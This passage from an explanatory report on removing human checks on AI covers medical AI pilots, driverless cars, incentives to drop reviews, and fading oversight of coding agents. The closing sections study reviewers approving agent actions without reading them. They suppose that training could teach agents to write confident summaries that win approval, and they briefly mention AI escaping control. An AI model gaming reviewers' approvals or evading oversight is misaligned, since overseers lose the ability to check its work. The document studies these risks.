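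Nolla's stages are smaller than Doctronic's. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next stage, of 500 patients, the AI prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions each day. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* gives 400 patients for the second stage, so the 500 may include the first 100. If the first 100 cases include no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate is still 3%, which is easier to accept for a skin cream than for a blood thinner. Nolla started in September, while the other two had not begun by early October.

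A state waiver also can't settle whether federal law allows this. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and some experts think an AI that makes treatment decisions is one. Doctronic regards its AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

### Sweden's randomised trial

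The Swedish trial, known as MASAI, tested AI in breast screening. Two radiologists there normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to AI-guided reading. In the AI-guided group, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. Most mammograms then went to one radiologist instead of two, while the riskiest still went to two.

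Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. They also found more cancers in the AI group, 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) compared with 262 (5.0 per 1,000). The share of women called back for further tests was only slightly higher.

Finding more cancers isn't necessarily better, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The researchers had therefore chosen another main measure, the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. These include tumours that the radiologists missed, so if AI-guided reading missed dangerous tumours, interval cancers should rise.

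Gommers and colleagues published the result in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| | AI-guided reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance that AI-guided reading would count as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. That margin allows up to about 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women in exchange for the saved work.

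The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.2, so the AI passed, but narrowly. On a standard calculation, 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82 would have raised the upper end to 1.21. If the two groups had had the same rate, the upper end would have been about 1.33, too high to pass even with 106,000 women in the trial. The result also doesn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers, since the confidence interval includes values above 1.

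Still, this is far better evidence than Utah has. Randomisation made the two groups alike, and the trial mainly measured what later happened to the women, so the AI's mistakes could show up even if a reviewer had agreed with them. The researchers could also measure the benefit and the harm in the same patients. The drawback is that the result came almost five years after the first woman joined, when newer versions of the AI were already available. The result also comes from Swedish radiologists using one AI product, and the experiments described earlier found that other radiologists may use AI advice badly.

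### A system that reports normal X-rays alone

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the report on a chest X-ray without a radiologist when it is highly confident that the scan is normal. Radiologists report the rest. In 2022, it received a CE mark, the certification that a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. Oxipit recommends that hospitals first run it on old scans, then use it under supervision, and only then let it report alone.

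In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner and colleagues tested an AI on chest X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. Specialists in chest imaging classified 1,100 as abnormal and 429 as normal. The AI flagged 99.1% of the abnormal scans as needing a radiologist, while the hospitals' original reports identified 72% of them as abnormal. The AI missed one of the 617 scans with critical findings.

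The AI cleared only 120 of the normal scans, or 28%, which would have saved a hospital about 8% of its chest X-ray readings. It also cleared ten abnormal scans, so about one in 13 of its 130 reports of a normal chest would have been wrong. That share was high despite the 99.1% because abnormal scans were very common among these patients. At a family doctor's practice, where most X-rays are normal, the AI could clear more scans and a smaller share of its reports would be wrong.

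A radiologist who checked those 130 scans might have caught some of the ten errors. But the original reports had missed more than a quarter of the abnormal scans, so the extra reading would have been an unreliable safeguard. The comparison with actual radiologists makes a reasonable case for letting the AI work alone, even though its errors would look bad against a standard of perfect reporting.

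### Comparing the three rules

| | Utah's waiver | The MASAI trial | ChestLink's certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI replaces | A doctor's approval before each renewal | The second radiologist on most scans | The only radiologist on some normal scans |
| Main evidence | Doctors' agreement with the AI | Cancers diagnosed after a clear result | Accuracy on scans with known answers |
| Condition fixed in advance | 250 patients, then 1,000 | No more than 20% more interval cancers | The general safety and performance rules for devices |
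| Who decides | State officials | Each screening service | A certifying body, then each hospital |

A case count is easy to apply and limits how many patients an untested system can reach, but it sets only how much evidence is needed, not how good the results must be. An AI would reach the 250th patient whether doctors agreed with it 80% or 99% of the time. Utah could fix this by adding a maximum rate of serious disagreement for each class of drug and having doctors from outside the company review the cases.

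Certification applies to a defined product and purpose, so a manufacturer that makes a significant change has to return to the certifying body. This gives some protection against the scope creep that worries Mello. But a certificate covers every hospital that buys the product, and the Danish results show how much the share of wrong reports depends on the patients. Each hospital therefore still has to run its own trial before it removes the radiologist's review.

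A randomised trial would suit Utah better than the MASAI figures suggest, because some important outcomes are common. Suppose 30% of patients normally go without their medicine for a week or more, and AI renewals reduce this to 25%. A trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with about 1,250 patients in each group. Doctronic's first two phases already cover that number, so the state would only need a second group of the same size who renewed in the usual way. To rule out a 20% rise in a serious harm that normally affects 1% of patients, the trial would need about 39,000 in each group, so the reviews of high-risk drugs would have to continue long after the trial had shown whether the service helps.

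## Driverless cars: removing the safety driver and the cost of waiting

A safety driver sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car, watches the road while the software steers and brakes, and takes over if it is about to make a mistake. She has to react while the car is moving, whereas a doctor in Utah's pilot can read the AI's decision before the patient gets the drug. Companies want to remove safety drivers eventually, because a taxi with expensive sensors and a paid driver costs more to run than an ordinary taxi.

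Safety drivers can easily become complacent, as can people who supervise autopilots. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for doing little to prevent complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

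### California's permits

California lets companies remove the safety driver in steps. A company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test with a driver, another to test without one, and a third to deploy the cars for public use. It also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the conditions the department adopted in April 2026. A company must drive 50,000 miles at each of the two testing stages, or 500,000 with heavy trucks. It must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operation are safe. Staff who help the cars remotely must meet licensing and training standards.

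Fifty thousand miles provide little evidence about crashes. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, put the human rate at 2.80 injury crashes per million miles in the cities where Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, then drove. At that rate, a car would have an 87% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have about a 25% chance. The mileage, like Utah's 250 patients, sets the length of the trial but not the result, so much depends on the safety case and the officials who read it.

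The DMV can revoke a permit if testing or deployment poses an "unreasonable risk" of injury, a term the rules don't define, according to Inside Global Tech, a legal blog. It can instead limit a company's fleet size, locations or speed, or the weather in which its cars may drive. The utilities commission can suspend its own permits, and federal regulators can seek a recall. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and the company must then direct its cars to leave within two minutes.

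The April rules also opened California to self-driving trucks. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed.

### Waymo's path to empty cars

Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project. In November 2017, it announced that its cars were driving near Phoenix with nobody at the wheel, and in October 2020 it opened its driverless service there to the public. California gave Waymo a permit for driverless testing in 2018, and the state's utilities commission let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023. NetChoice, a technology lobby group, says Waymo now provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 11 US cities.

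The cars still have some human help, through a form of escalation. If the software has low confidence about how to get past a blocked lane, for example, the car can contact a remote assistant, who suggests what to do but does not steer.

Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers covers more than 220 million driverless miles in five areas up to March 2026. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) gives the percentages and EVwire gives the number of crashes avoided, so readers can combine them to estimate roughly how many crashes there were.

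| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Involving Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | About 48 | About 3 | 94% |
| An airbag deployed | About 373 | About 67 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | About 862 | About 155 | 82% |

Waymo did the analysis itself, counting every crash of these types that involved one of its cars, whoever was at fault. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the analysis, which derives the human rates from state crash data. The benchmarks on Waymo's safety site cover surface streets but not motorways.

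Three serious crashes is a small number, but even with a generous allowance for chance, the reduction is still around 80%. The choice of benchmark is a bigger source of doubt. Phil Koopman, the safety engineer who warned about concentrated risks, objects to comparing a new car full of safety features with an average that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. For someone who would otherwise have taken a modern taxi with a sober driver, the reduction in risk is less than 94%.

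Outsiders can check only part of this. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also reaches that conclusion, but it relies on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies had to report their crashes but not their miles, so nobody could calculate their crash rates. California's new rules require companies to report their mileage.

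The effect on deaths remains uncertain. Koopman concludes in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that no company has enough data to compare fatality rates. Waymo's figure of 220 million miles is below the 275 million without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed. Waymo has probably passed 275 million by now, but one of its cars has already been in a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car.

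### Cruise's suspension

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, received permission on the same day as Waymo to offer paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco. Less than two months later, on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

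On 24 October, the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It let the company keep testing with safety drivers, which in effect moved Cruise back to the first stage. Officials said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about them. According to the DMV, the company had not initially shown it the video of the car dragging the woman.

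Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct their software, but found it harder to regain trust. It stopped driverless operations nationwide within days of the suspension. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the robotaxi business, stopped funding it in December 2024 and later absorbed Cruise into its work on driver assistance.

### Tesla's empty seats

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. Texas required no state permit for driverless cars at the time, so Tesla did not have to follow a sequence like California's. Each car carried a monitor in the front passenger seat, who was supposed to intervene if necessary. Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers* reports that Tesla tested cars without monitors in December and began offering rides in a few of them in January 2026, while the rest of the fleet kept its monitors.

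When Tesla first ran robotaxis without a supervisor on board, it may only have moved the supervisor to another car. Passengers saw other cars following the taxis, and SlashGear's *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised* suggests that staff in those cars could intervene. Neither Tesla nor its chief executive, Elon Musk, had publicly explained what the following cars were for.

By August, Tesla's whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). The evidence came from Robotaxi Tracker, an outside website (IT之家, 2026, *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行*). On 3 September, Tesla announced that it had passed one million miles without monitors, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

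Waymo passed the same million-mile mark in early 2023. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions over that distance that were serious enough for a police report. Tesla's announcement gives the distance but no comparable crash rate. Even a full list of crashes would prove little after a million miles, since average human drivers would have only about three injury crashes in that distance.

### Aurora's observer

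Aurora began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. At first, an observer sat in the back. A few weeks later, the truck maker Paccar asked Aurora to put someone in the driver's seat because the truck still contained prototype parts, according to ABC15's *Aurora ready to roll out driverless trucks in Phoenix*.

*Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports Aurora's statement that the change had nothing to do with safety or technical problems. The observer watched the trip and could help if the truck broke down, but was not a safety driver and did not interact with the truck while it drove itself. If so, the observer's catch rate for driving errors was zero, and the company was paying for reassurance and roadside help.

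In July 2026, Aurora launched International trucks with nobody in the front seats, though a member of its roadside team may still ride in the back on some trips. Aurora's whole fleet had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June. FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* reports that Paccar and Volvo had not fully approved trips without an observer in their trucks.

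### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

All these companies had to decide when their vehicles were safe enough. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND asked how many people would die while regulators waited for safer ones. They compared letting consumers buy self-driving cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

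For each year, a simplified form of the calculation is

lives saved = D · a · g

where D is the number of road deaths without self-driving cars, a is the share of miles that they drive, and g is how much safer they are than human drivers. If 40,000 people would otherwise die, and cars that are 90% safer drive half the miles, they save 18,000 lives that year.

Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions. Waiting never resulted in fewer deaths in the long run, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Early release also resulted in fewer deaths in the short run in nearly all scenarios. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), early release could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30 years.

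RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In one, consumers can buy driverless cars from 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035 and drive 80% of all miles after 40 years, saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, and the cars drive 80% of all miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

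Kalra's husband was a co-founder of Nuro, a self-driving car company, when the report came out. RAND disclosed this and stated that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report, which also went through peer review.

### The assumptions behind the result

The most important assumption is that cars improve slowly unless many people use them. Even a rough version of the model shows this. Suppose 52,000 people a year would die without self-driving cars, and safety and adoption rise linearly to the levels in RAND's scenarios. The early release then saves 1.09 million lives and the late one 560,000, close to RAND's figures. The other rows of the table assume a shorter wait.

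| Release | Safety at release | Years to reach 80% of miles | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10% better, rising to 90% by 2035 | 40 | 1,090,000 |
| 2040 | 90% better | 30 | 560,000 |
| 2030 | 90% better | 30 | 940,000 |
| 2025 | 90% better | 30 | 1,120,000 |
| 2025 | 90% better | 40 | 940,000 |

If testing alone could make driverless cars 90% safer within five years, waiting would save slightly more lives than releasing them immediately, provided that people then adopted them faster. If adoption still took 40 years, the five-year wait would lead to about 150,000 more deaths. The case against waiting therefore depends on how long the wait lasts and whether people adopt safer cars more quickly.

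Cars that are barely safer than human drivers save relatively few lives directly. In the simplified early-release scenario, only about 7% of the lives saved by 2070 are saved before 2035. Almost all the benefit of early release comes later, because more people already have driverless cars by the time the cars become very safe.

The number of scenarios adds less support than it might seem. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model doesn't predict how quickly cars will improve or people will adopt them. Users supply these assumptions, so running the model 500 times shows how the answer varies over the chosen range, but not which part of that range is realistic.

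Waymo's record suggests that driverless cars can improve rapidly without wide deployment, at least in avoiding injuries in selected cities. Kusano and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over Waymo's first 7.14 million driverless miles, 85% below the human benchmark. That is little driving by national standards, since Americans cover the same distance in little more than a minute. Waymo had also done years of testing with safety drivers and in simulators, but it had not put its cars into widespread use. Kalra and Groves had considered rapid improvement without wide deployment implausible, and Groves told Medical Xpress in 2017 that nearly perfect cars might be extremely difficult to achieve without it.

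The reduction after 220 million miles was 82%, so a thirtyfold increase in driving did not obviously improve it further. The early figure comes from only about three crashes, and the later one includes new cities, so they could hide some improvement. Still, Waymo seems to have passed RAND's 75% mark for injury crashes while its fleet was small. RAND was considering cars that people could buy and drive almost anywhere, which is a harder problem. Groves correctly predicted that cars might offer large benefits in some conditions long before they could handle all of them.

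Road deaths also depend on how much people drive. If self-driving cars are 10% safer per mile but people use them to travel 12% farther, deaths rise slightly. RAND's model can include this effect. Koopman argues that regulators should look at deaths per person as well as per mile, because cheap robotaxis may draw people away from trains and buses, which are safer. At Waymo's reported crash rates, people would have to travel several times as far before injuries rose, so this is mostly a problem for cars released when they are 10% safer.

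### A backlash after early crashes

Kalra acknowledged that a crash could provoke a backlash large enough to halt the industry and cost more lives than anything else. If early release led to a ban until 2050, and cars that are 90% safer then spread as in RAND's late-release scenario, they would save only about 250,000 lives by 2070. Early release still beats waiting until 2040 if the chance of such a ban is below 63%, but it beats waiting until 2030 only if the chance is below about 19%. A modest risk of backlash can therefore justify waiting ten years, though hardly 20.

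So far, the damage from a crash has fallen mainly on the company responsible. After Herzberg's death, Uber stopped testing on public roads for months, and in 2020 it gave up its self-driving unit to Aurora. Cruise never recovered from its suspension. Their competitor Waymo kept expanding. Its low crash rate presumably helped, so these cases don't show that the public would tolerate thousands of crashes by cars that are only 10% safer.

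People also object to driverless cars for reasons that RAND's count of deaths leaves out. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) analyses public comments to the utilities commission about paid driverless rides in San Francisco. Commenters complained of erratic driving and worried about emergency vehicles and job losses. The comments came from people who chose to write, so they show what opponents cared about but not how many opponents there were.

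A lower death toll can also hide harm to particular people. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes the cost of delay as perhaps the strongest argument against spending time on the ethics of these cars. In reply, it draws on the philosopher Patrick Lin's argument that a fall in total deaths may be unacceptable if more cyclists die. Koopman makes a similar point with an invented case in which annual road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but all the dead are children hit by speeding robotaxis at school crossings.

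Koopman wants a driverless car to be no more dangerous than a human driver overall, put no group at greater risk, obey traffic laws and avoid crashes that a competent driver would avoid. Once a car meets all four minimum standards, he sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect. Kalra and Groves similarly suggest that a standard somewhere between 10% safer than a human driver and nearly perfect may save the most lives. The practical disagreement is over how much evidence a company should provide about each group and each kind of crash.

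### RAND's scenario and the years since

In RAND's early-release scenario, consumers buy self-driving cars in 2020. As of October 2026, Tesla still had not delivered its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, to private customers. *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) reports that the company hopes to deliver some by the end of the year, but that buyers won't be able to use them.

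Driverless cars reached the public as a taxi service. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or roughly 0.006% of all miles driven in the United States. If adoption had grown in a straight line from 2020, that share would now be about 12%.

Regulators caused little of this delay. No federal rule required cars to be 75% or 90% safer, and Texas had required less than California. Companies took longer than expected to build cars that could drive alone even in selected cities. RAND estimated how many lives might be lost under a strict rule if safe cars were ready for sale, so its figures don't measure how many people have died because of the actual delay.

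### Output lost by waiting

RAND counted deaths from people continuing to drive themselves. Passengers already benefit from the software while a safety driver watches it, so keeping the safety driver does not directly cause those deaths. The main cost is the safety driver's labour, which leads to deaths only if paying for it keeps the service too expensive or too small to replace human driving.

In trucking, the time saved by removing the driver can matter as much as the wage. Jacobs, in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*, reports that Aurora's trucks take about 15 hours from Fort Worth to Phoenix. A human may drive for only 11 hours before a ten-hour rest and must also take a half-hour break. At the same speed, a lone driver would need about 25.5 hours. Two drivers could take turns and avoid the overnight stop, but the carrier would have to pay both.

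The American Transportation Research Institute, a trucking industry body, put drivers' wages and benefits at about $1 a mile in 2024. At that rate, Aurora's 440,000 driverless miles replaced about $440,000 of driver labour, before subtracting the cost of the observers. The company lost $816 million in 2025. Almost all the gains from removing the driver are still to come, so keeping an observer for a few more months costs little unless it delays the larger fleet.

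Figures for remote staff are hard to compare. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per car, who intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars. Cruise's figure covers a wider range of staff than Waymo's, which leaves out cleaners, technicians and roadside crews.

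If Waymo's cars average 15 miles an hour, which is only a guess, driving 4 million miles a week takes them 267,000 hours. The remote assistants work about 12,000 hours a week, or 4% of that. Putting a safety driver in every car at $20 an hour would cost Waymo about $280 million a year. At its current crash rate, its cars would be in about 146 injury crashes a year, about three of them serious. If safety drivers prevented half of these crashes and caused none, each prevented crash would cost about $3.8 million. That is far more than the harm from a typical minor injury, but the calculation would change quickly if a software update made serious crashes more common.

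## What pushes organisations to drop, keep or restore the check

Firms that count only the harm they bear, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, may drop a human check too early. A robotaxi company, for example, pays its safety drivers but may bear only part of the harm if a crash injures a cyclist who isn't a customer.

The break-even error rate in the claims example, 1.8%, counts the whole loss from an error, whoever suffers it. Suppose customers bear half of every loss, through underpaid claims and hours spent on appeals. The insurer then counts only $200 for a missed error and $50 for a wrongful override, so its private break-even rate is

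(4 + 0.01 × 50) / (0.7 × 200 + 0.01 × 50) ≈ 3.2%

At error rates between 1.8% and 3.2%, the insurer profits from dropping the check, but its customers lose more than it gains. At 2%, for example, the insurer gains about $17,000 a month and its customers lose about $23,000.

### When a rival drops the check

Mistakes by one insurer's software can also make customers distrust the whole industry. Suppose each insurer that drops the check loses $25,000 a month in sales and causes each competitor to lose the same amount. An insurer without competitors would then keep the check, because dropping it would save $17,000 but lose $25,000 in sales.

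When two insurers compete and only one drops the check, that insurer pays claims faster and takes customers worth $20,000 a month from the other. If both start out earning $100,000 a month, their monthly profits in thousands of dollars are as follows (all figures are invented).

| | B keeps the check | B drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the check | A 100, B 100 | A 55, B 112 |
| A drops the check | A 112, B 55 | A 67, B 67 |

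A and B each earn $12,000 more by dropping the check, whatever the other does. So both drop it, and each earns $67,000 instead of the $100,000 it earned before. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The two insurers might still keep their checks, because they face the same choice every month. If A dropped its check and B took a year to respond, A would gain $144,000. But once B dropped its check too, A would earn $33,000 a month less than at the start, and would lose the whole gain within five months. With 20 insurers, checks are harder to sustain, because each insurer has less influence on the industry's reputation and nobody can punish one without hurting the rest.

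Competition can also push companies to drop the check when they should. At an error rate of 1%, dropping it saves the insurer about $31,000 a month and costs its customers about $9,000. If so few errors do little damage to trust, dropping the check is worthwhile, and pressure from a rival only makes it happen sooner.

### Liability and insurance

Suppose a law now makes insurers compensate customers in full. At an error rate of 2%, compensation costs an insurer about $17,000 a month with the check and $40,000 without it. The insurer still pays some compensation with the check because clerks miss some errors and introduce others.

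| With full compensation | B keeps the check | B drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the check | A 83, B 83 | A 38, B 72 |
| A drops the check | A 72, B 38 | A 27, B 27 |

Each insurer now earns $11,000 more by keeping the check, whatever the other does. But this works only if customers notice the errors and ask for compensation. If fewer than about 52% of the losses lead to compensation, dropping the check is profitable again.

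That share may be hard to reach when each loss is small. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars after its chatbot misinformed him about a discount for bereaved travellers. Most people would not go to a tribunal over such a sum. Companies can also try to exclude liability in their terms of service, as Doctronic did before Utah's officials objected.

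Liability insurance can undo the effect of a liability law. If the claims insurer pays $30,000 a month for cover with or without the check, someone else pays for the additional errors, and the claims insurer again gains $12,000 by dropping the check. If the premium is $17,000 with the check and $40,000 without it, the claims insurer still has an incentive to keep it. To set the right premium, the company selling the cover needs access to audit results that show whether the clerks really review the claims. It could also make the claims insurer pay the first part of each loss.

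Some insurers would rather not cover AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. A company without cover bears its own losses, so it has more reason to be careful, unless it is so small that a large judgment would bankrupt it.

### Shulman on competition between countries

Countries have no common court that could make them pay for the risks they impose on each other. Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, discussed this situation in a 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He imagines a future in which AI and robots can do almost all work and the economy doubles within months.

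Shulman thinks some slowing for safety would be reasonable in that situation, even for people who favour fast growth. They might accept an economy that doubles every year instead of every month, because politics could not keep up with the faster pace. He compares this to a British prime minister elected in 1800 still being in office today because the next election hasn't happened yet. He also worries that AI could escape control, or that new biological weapons could arrive before the defences against them.

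But a country that slows down alone falls behind. Regions that allow rapid building could become enormously rich and might gain military dominance, so others would feel pressure to follow. If the United States held back, for example, the United Arab Emirates could build rapidly and multiply its income. A government that finds the pace frightening has even more reason to fear a rival that moves faster, so its fear doesn't remove the pressure to keep up.

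Shulman considers nuclear power a poor comparison for AI, though many people expect regulation to hold AI back as it held back nuclear power. Germany could close its reactors without becoming militarily helpless, and the countries that kept theirs could not supply the whole world with cheap electricity. He thinks nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, since the great powers either built them or relied on an ally that had them.

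He has some hope that the world would not go at full speed and thinks a significant slowdown is possible if the great powers agree to limit each other's military advantage. He doubts they would restrict growth drastically, partly because voters would want the disease cures it could bring. The second part of the interview, also from 80,000 Hours, opens with the remark that a pause matters more later and that a voluntary early pause may use up the opportunity.

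The argument is strongest for a technology that multiplies a country's income. The country in the earlier example gives up $6 billion over five years by having clerks approve claims, and no rival could use that loss to gain military dominance. Keeping people in charge of weapons research or military planning might set a country back much more relative to its rivals, so the pressure to remove them would probably appear in those areas first.

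### How a check fades without a decision

Reviewers often do less checking each month, even though nobody has decided to drop the check and the official procedure hasn't changed. Coding agents provide the best data on this because the software records every approval.

Users of the coding agent Claude Code had to approve each action by default, but could switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the study of experienced users mentioned earlier, found that new users ran about 20% of their sessions with full automatic approval, compared with over 40% among people who had used the agent for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between instructions), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people who always wanted it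 but took a while to change the setting.

More complex work can get less human supervision. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. The company could see only part of its customers' systems, so some customers may have reviewed the work later.

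People who still approve each action may do so without reading it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users weren't reading them. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented, so they were willing to object when they had something substantial to judge.

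The company measured the catch rate by having 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This resembles the automation complacency seen in aviation, though it set in within a single session. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose.

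If the insurer's clerks caught just 13.6% of errors, the check would pay for itself only when the AI got more than about 9% of claims wrong. A manager who still assumed they caught 70% would keep paying for a check that missed most errors.

Many users had already loosened the check themselves. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped relying on these requests in new sessions on its individual and team plans. An AI now screens each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that AI screening remained optional for large companies at first, and that Anthropic still advises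 people to review high-risk changes themselves. Anthropic published its figures to justify changing its own product, so they need independent confirmation.

Reviewers can also lose influence over decisions that are formally still theirs. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with a coding agent. They chose the option that the agent favoured 86% of the time. The researchers had assigned the agent's preference at random, so the high rate can't be explained by the agent usually favouring the better option. Such decisions often have several reasonable answers, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake. But an organisation that keeps experts for their judgement would want to know how much the software influences it.

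Tired reviewers seem to understand less of what they approve. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that those who considered monitoring more demanding were more likely to admit approving code they did not fully understand. The survey can't show which caused which. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about 23 ways agents fail. The failures users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. If they are right, a check that has become superficial will still catch minor faults, and so may appear to work.

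*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires. Users have a task to finish and must also judge whether each step is safe, while the agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than they can read them, so they cope by approving out of habit. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so their skills fade, as Bainbridge warned of automation in general.

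Mitchell and colleagues warn that training could make this worse. If a developer treats users' approvals as a sign of good work, a hasty approval counts as much as a careful one. The agent may then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve, and users will look even less closely. Nobody has yet shown this happening at scale, and much of their other evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from users' own accounts.

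One objection is that people will learn how far to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for someone to read, whereas an agent acts. They also argue that better explanations would not be enough, because a tired person may not read them and wrong ones can mislead people.

They would rather change the reviewer's job. She could record her own judgement before seeing the agent's, review related actions together, rotate between tasks and regularly work without AI. She also shouldn't benefit from approving the output. That last condition is hard to meet with coding agents, because the developer who approves an action usually wants the feature finished. It is easier to meet in an insurance office, as long as the manager doesn't pay clerks by the number of claims they approve.

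Organisations can also measure whether reviewers still examine the AI's proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy than company policy allows. It recommends tracking how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and the quality of a sample of reviews. If clerks who used to spend two minutes on a claim now approve it in ten seconds, the insurer has in effect begun autonomous use without the trial or volume limit that should have come first. But these measurements are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and clerks who know about them may just wait two minutes before approving a claim.

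### What the law requires of the person

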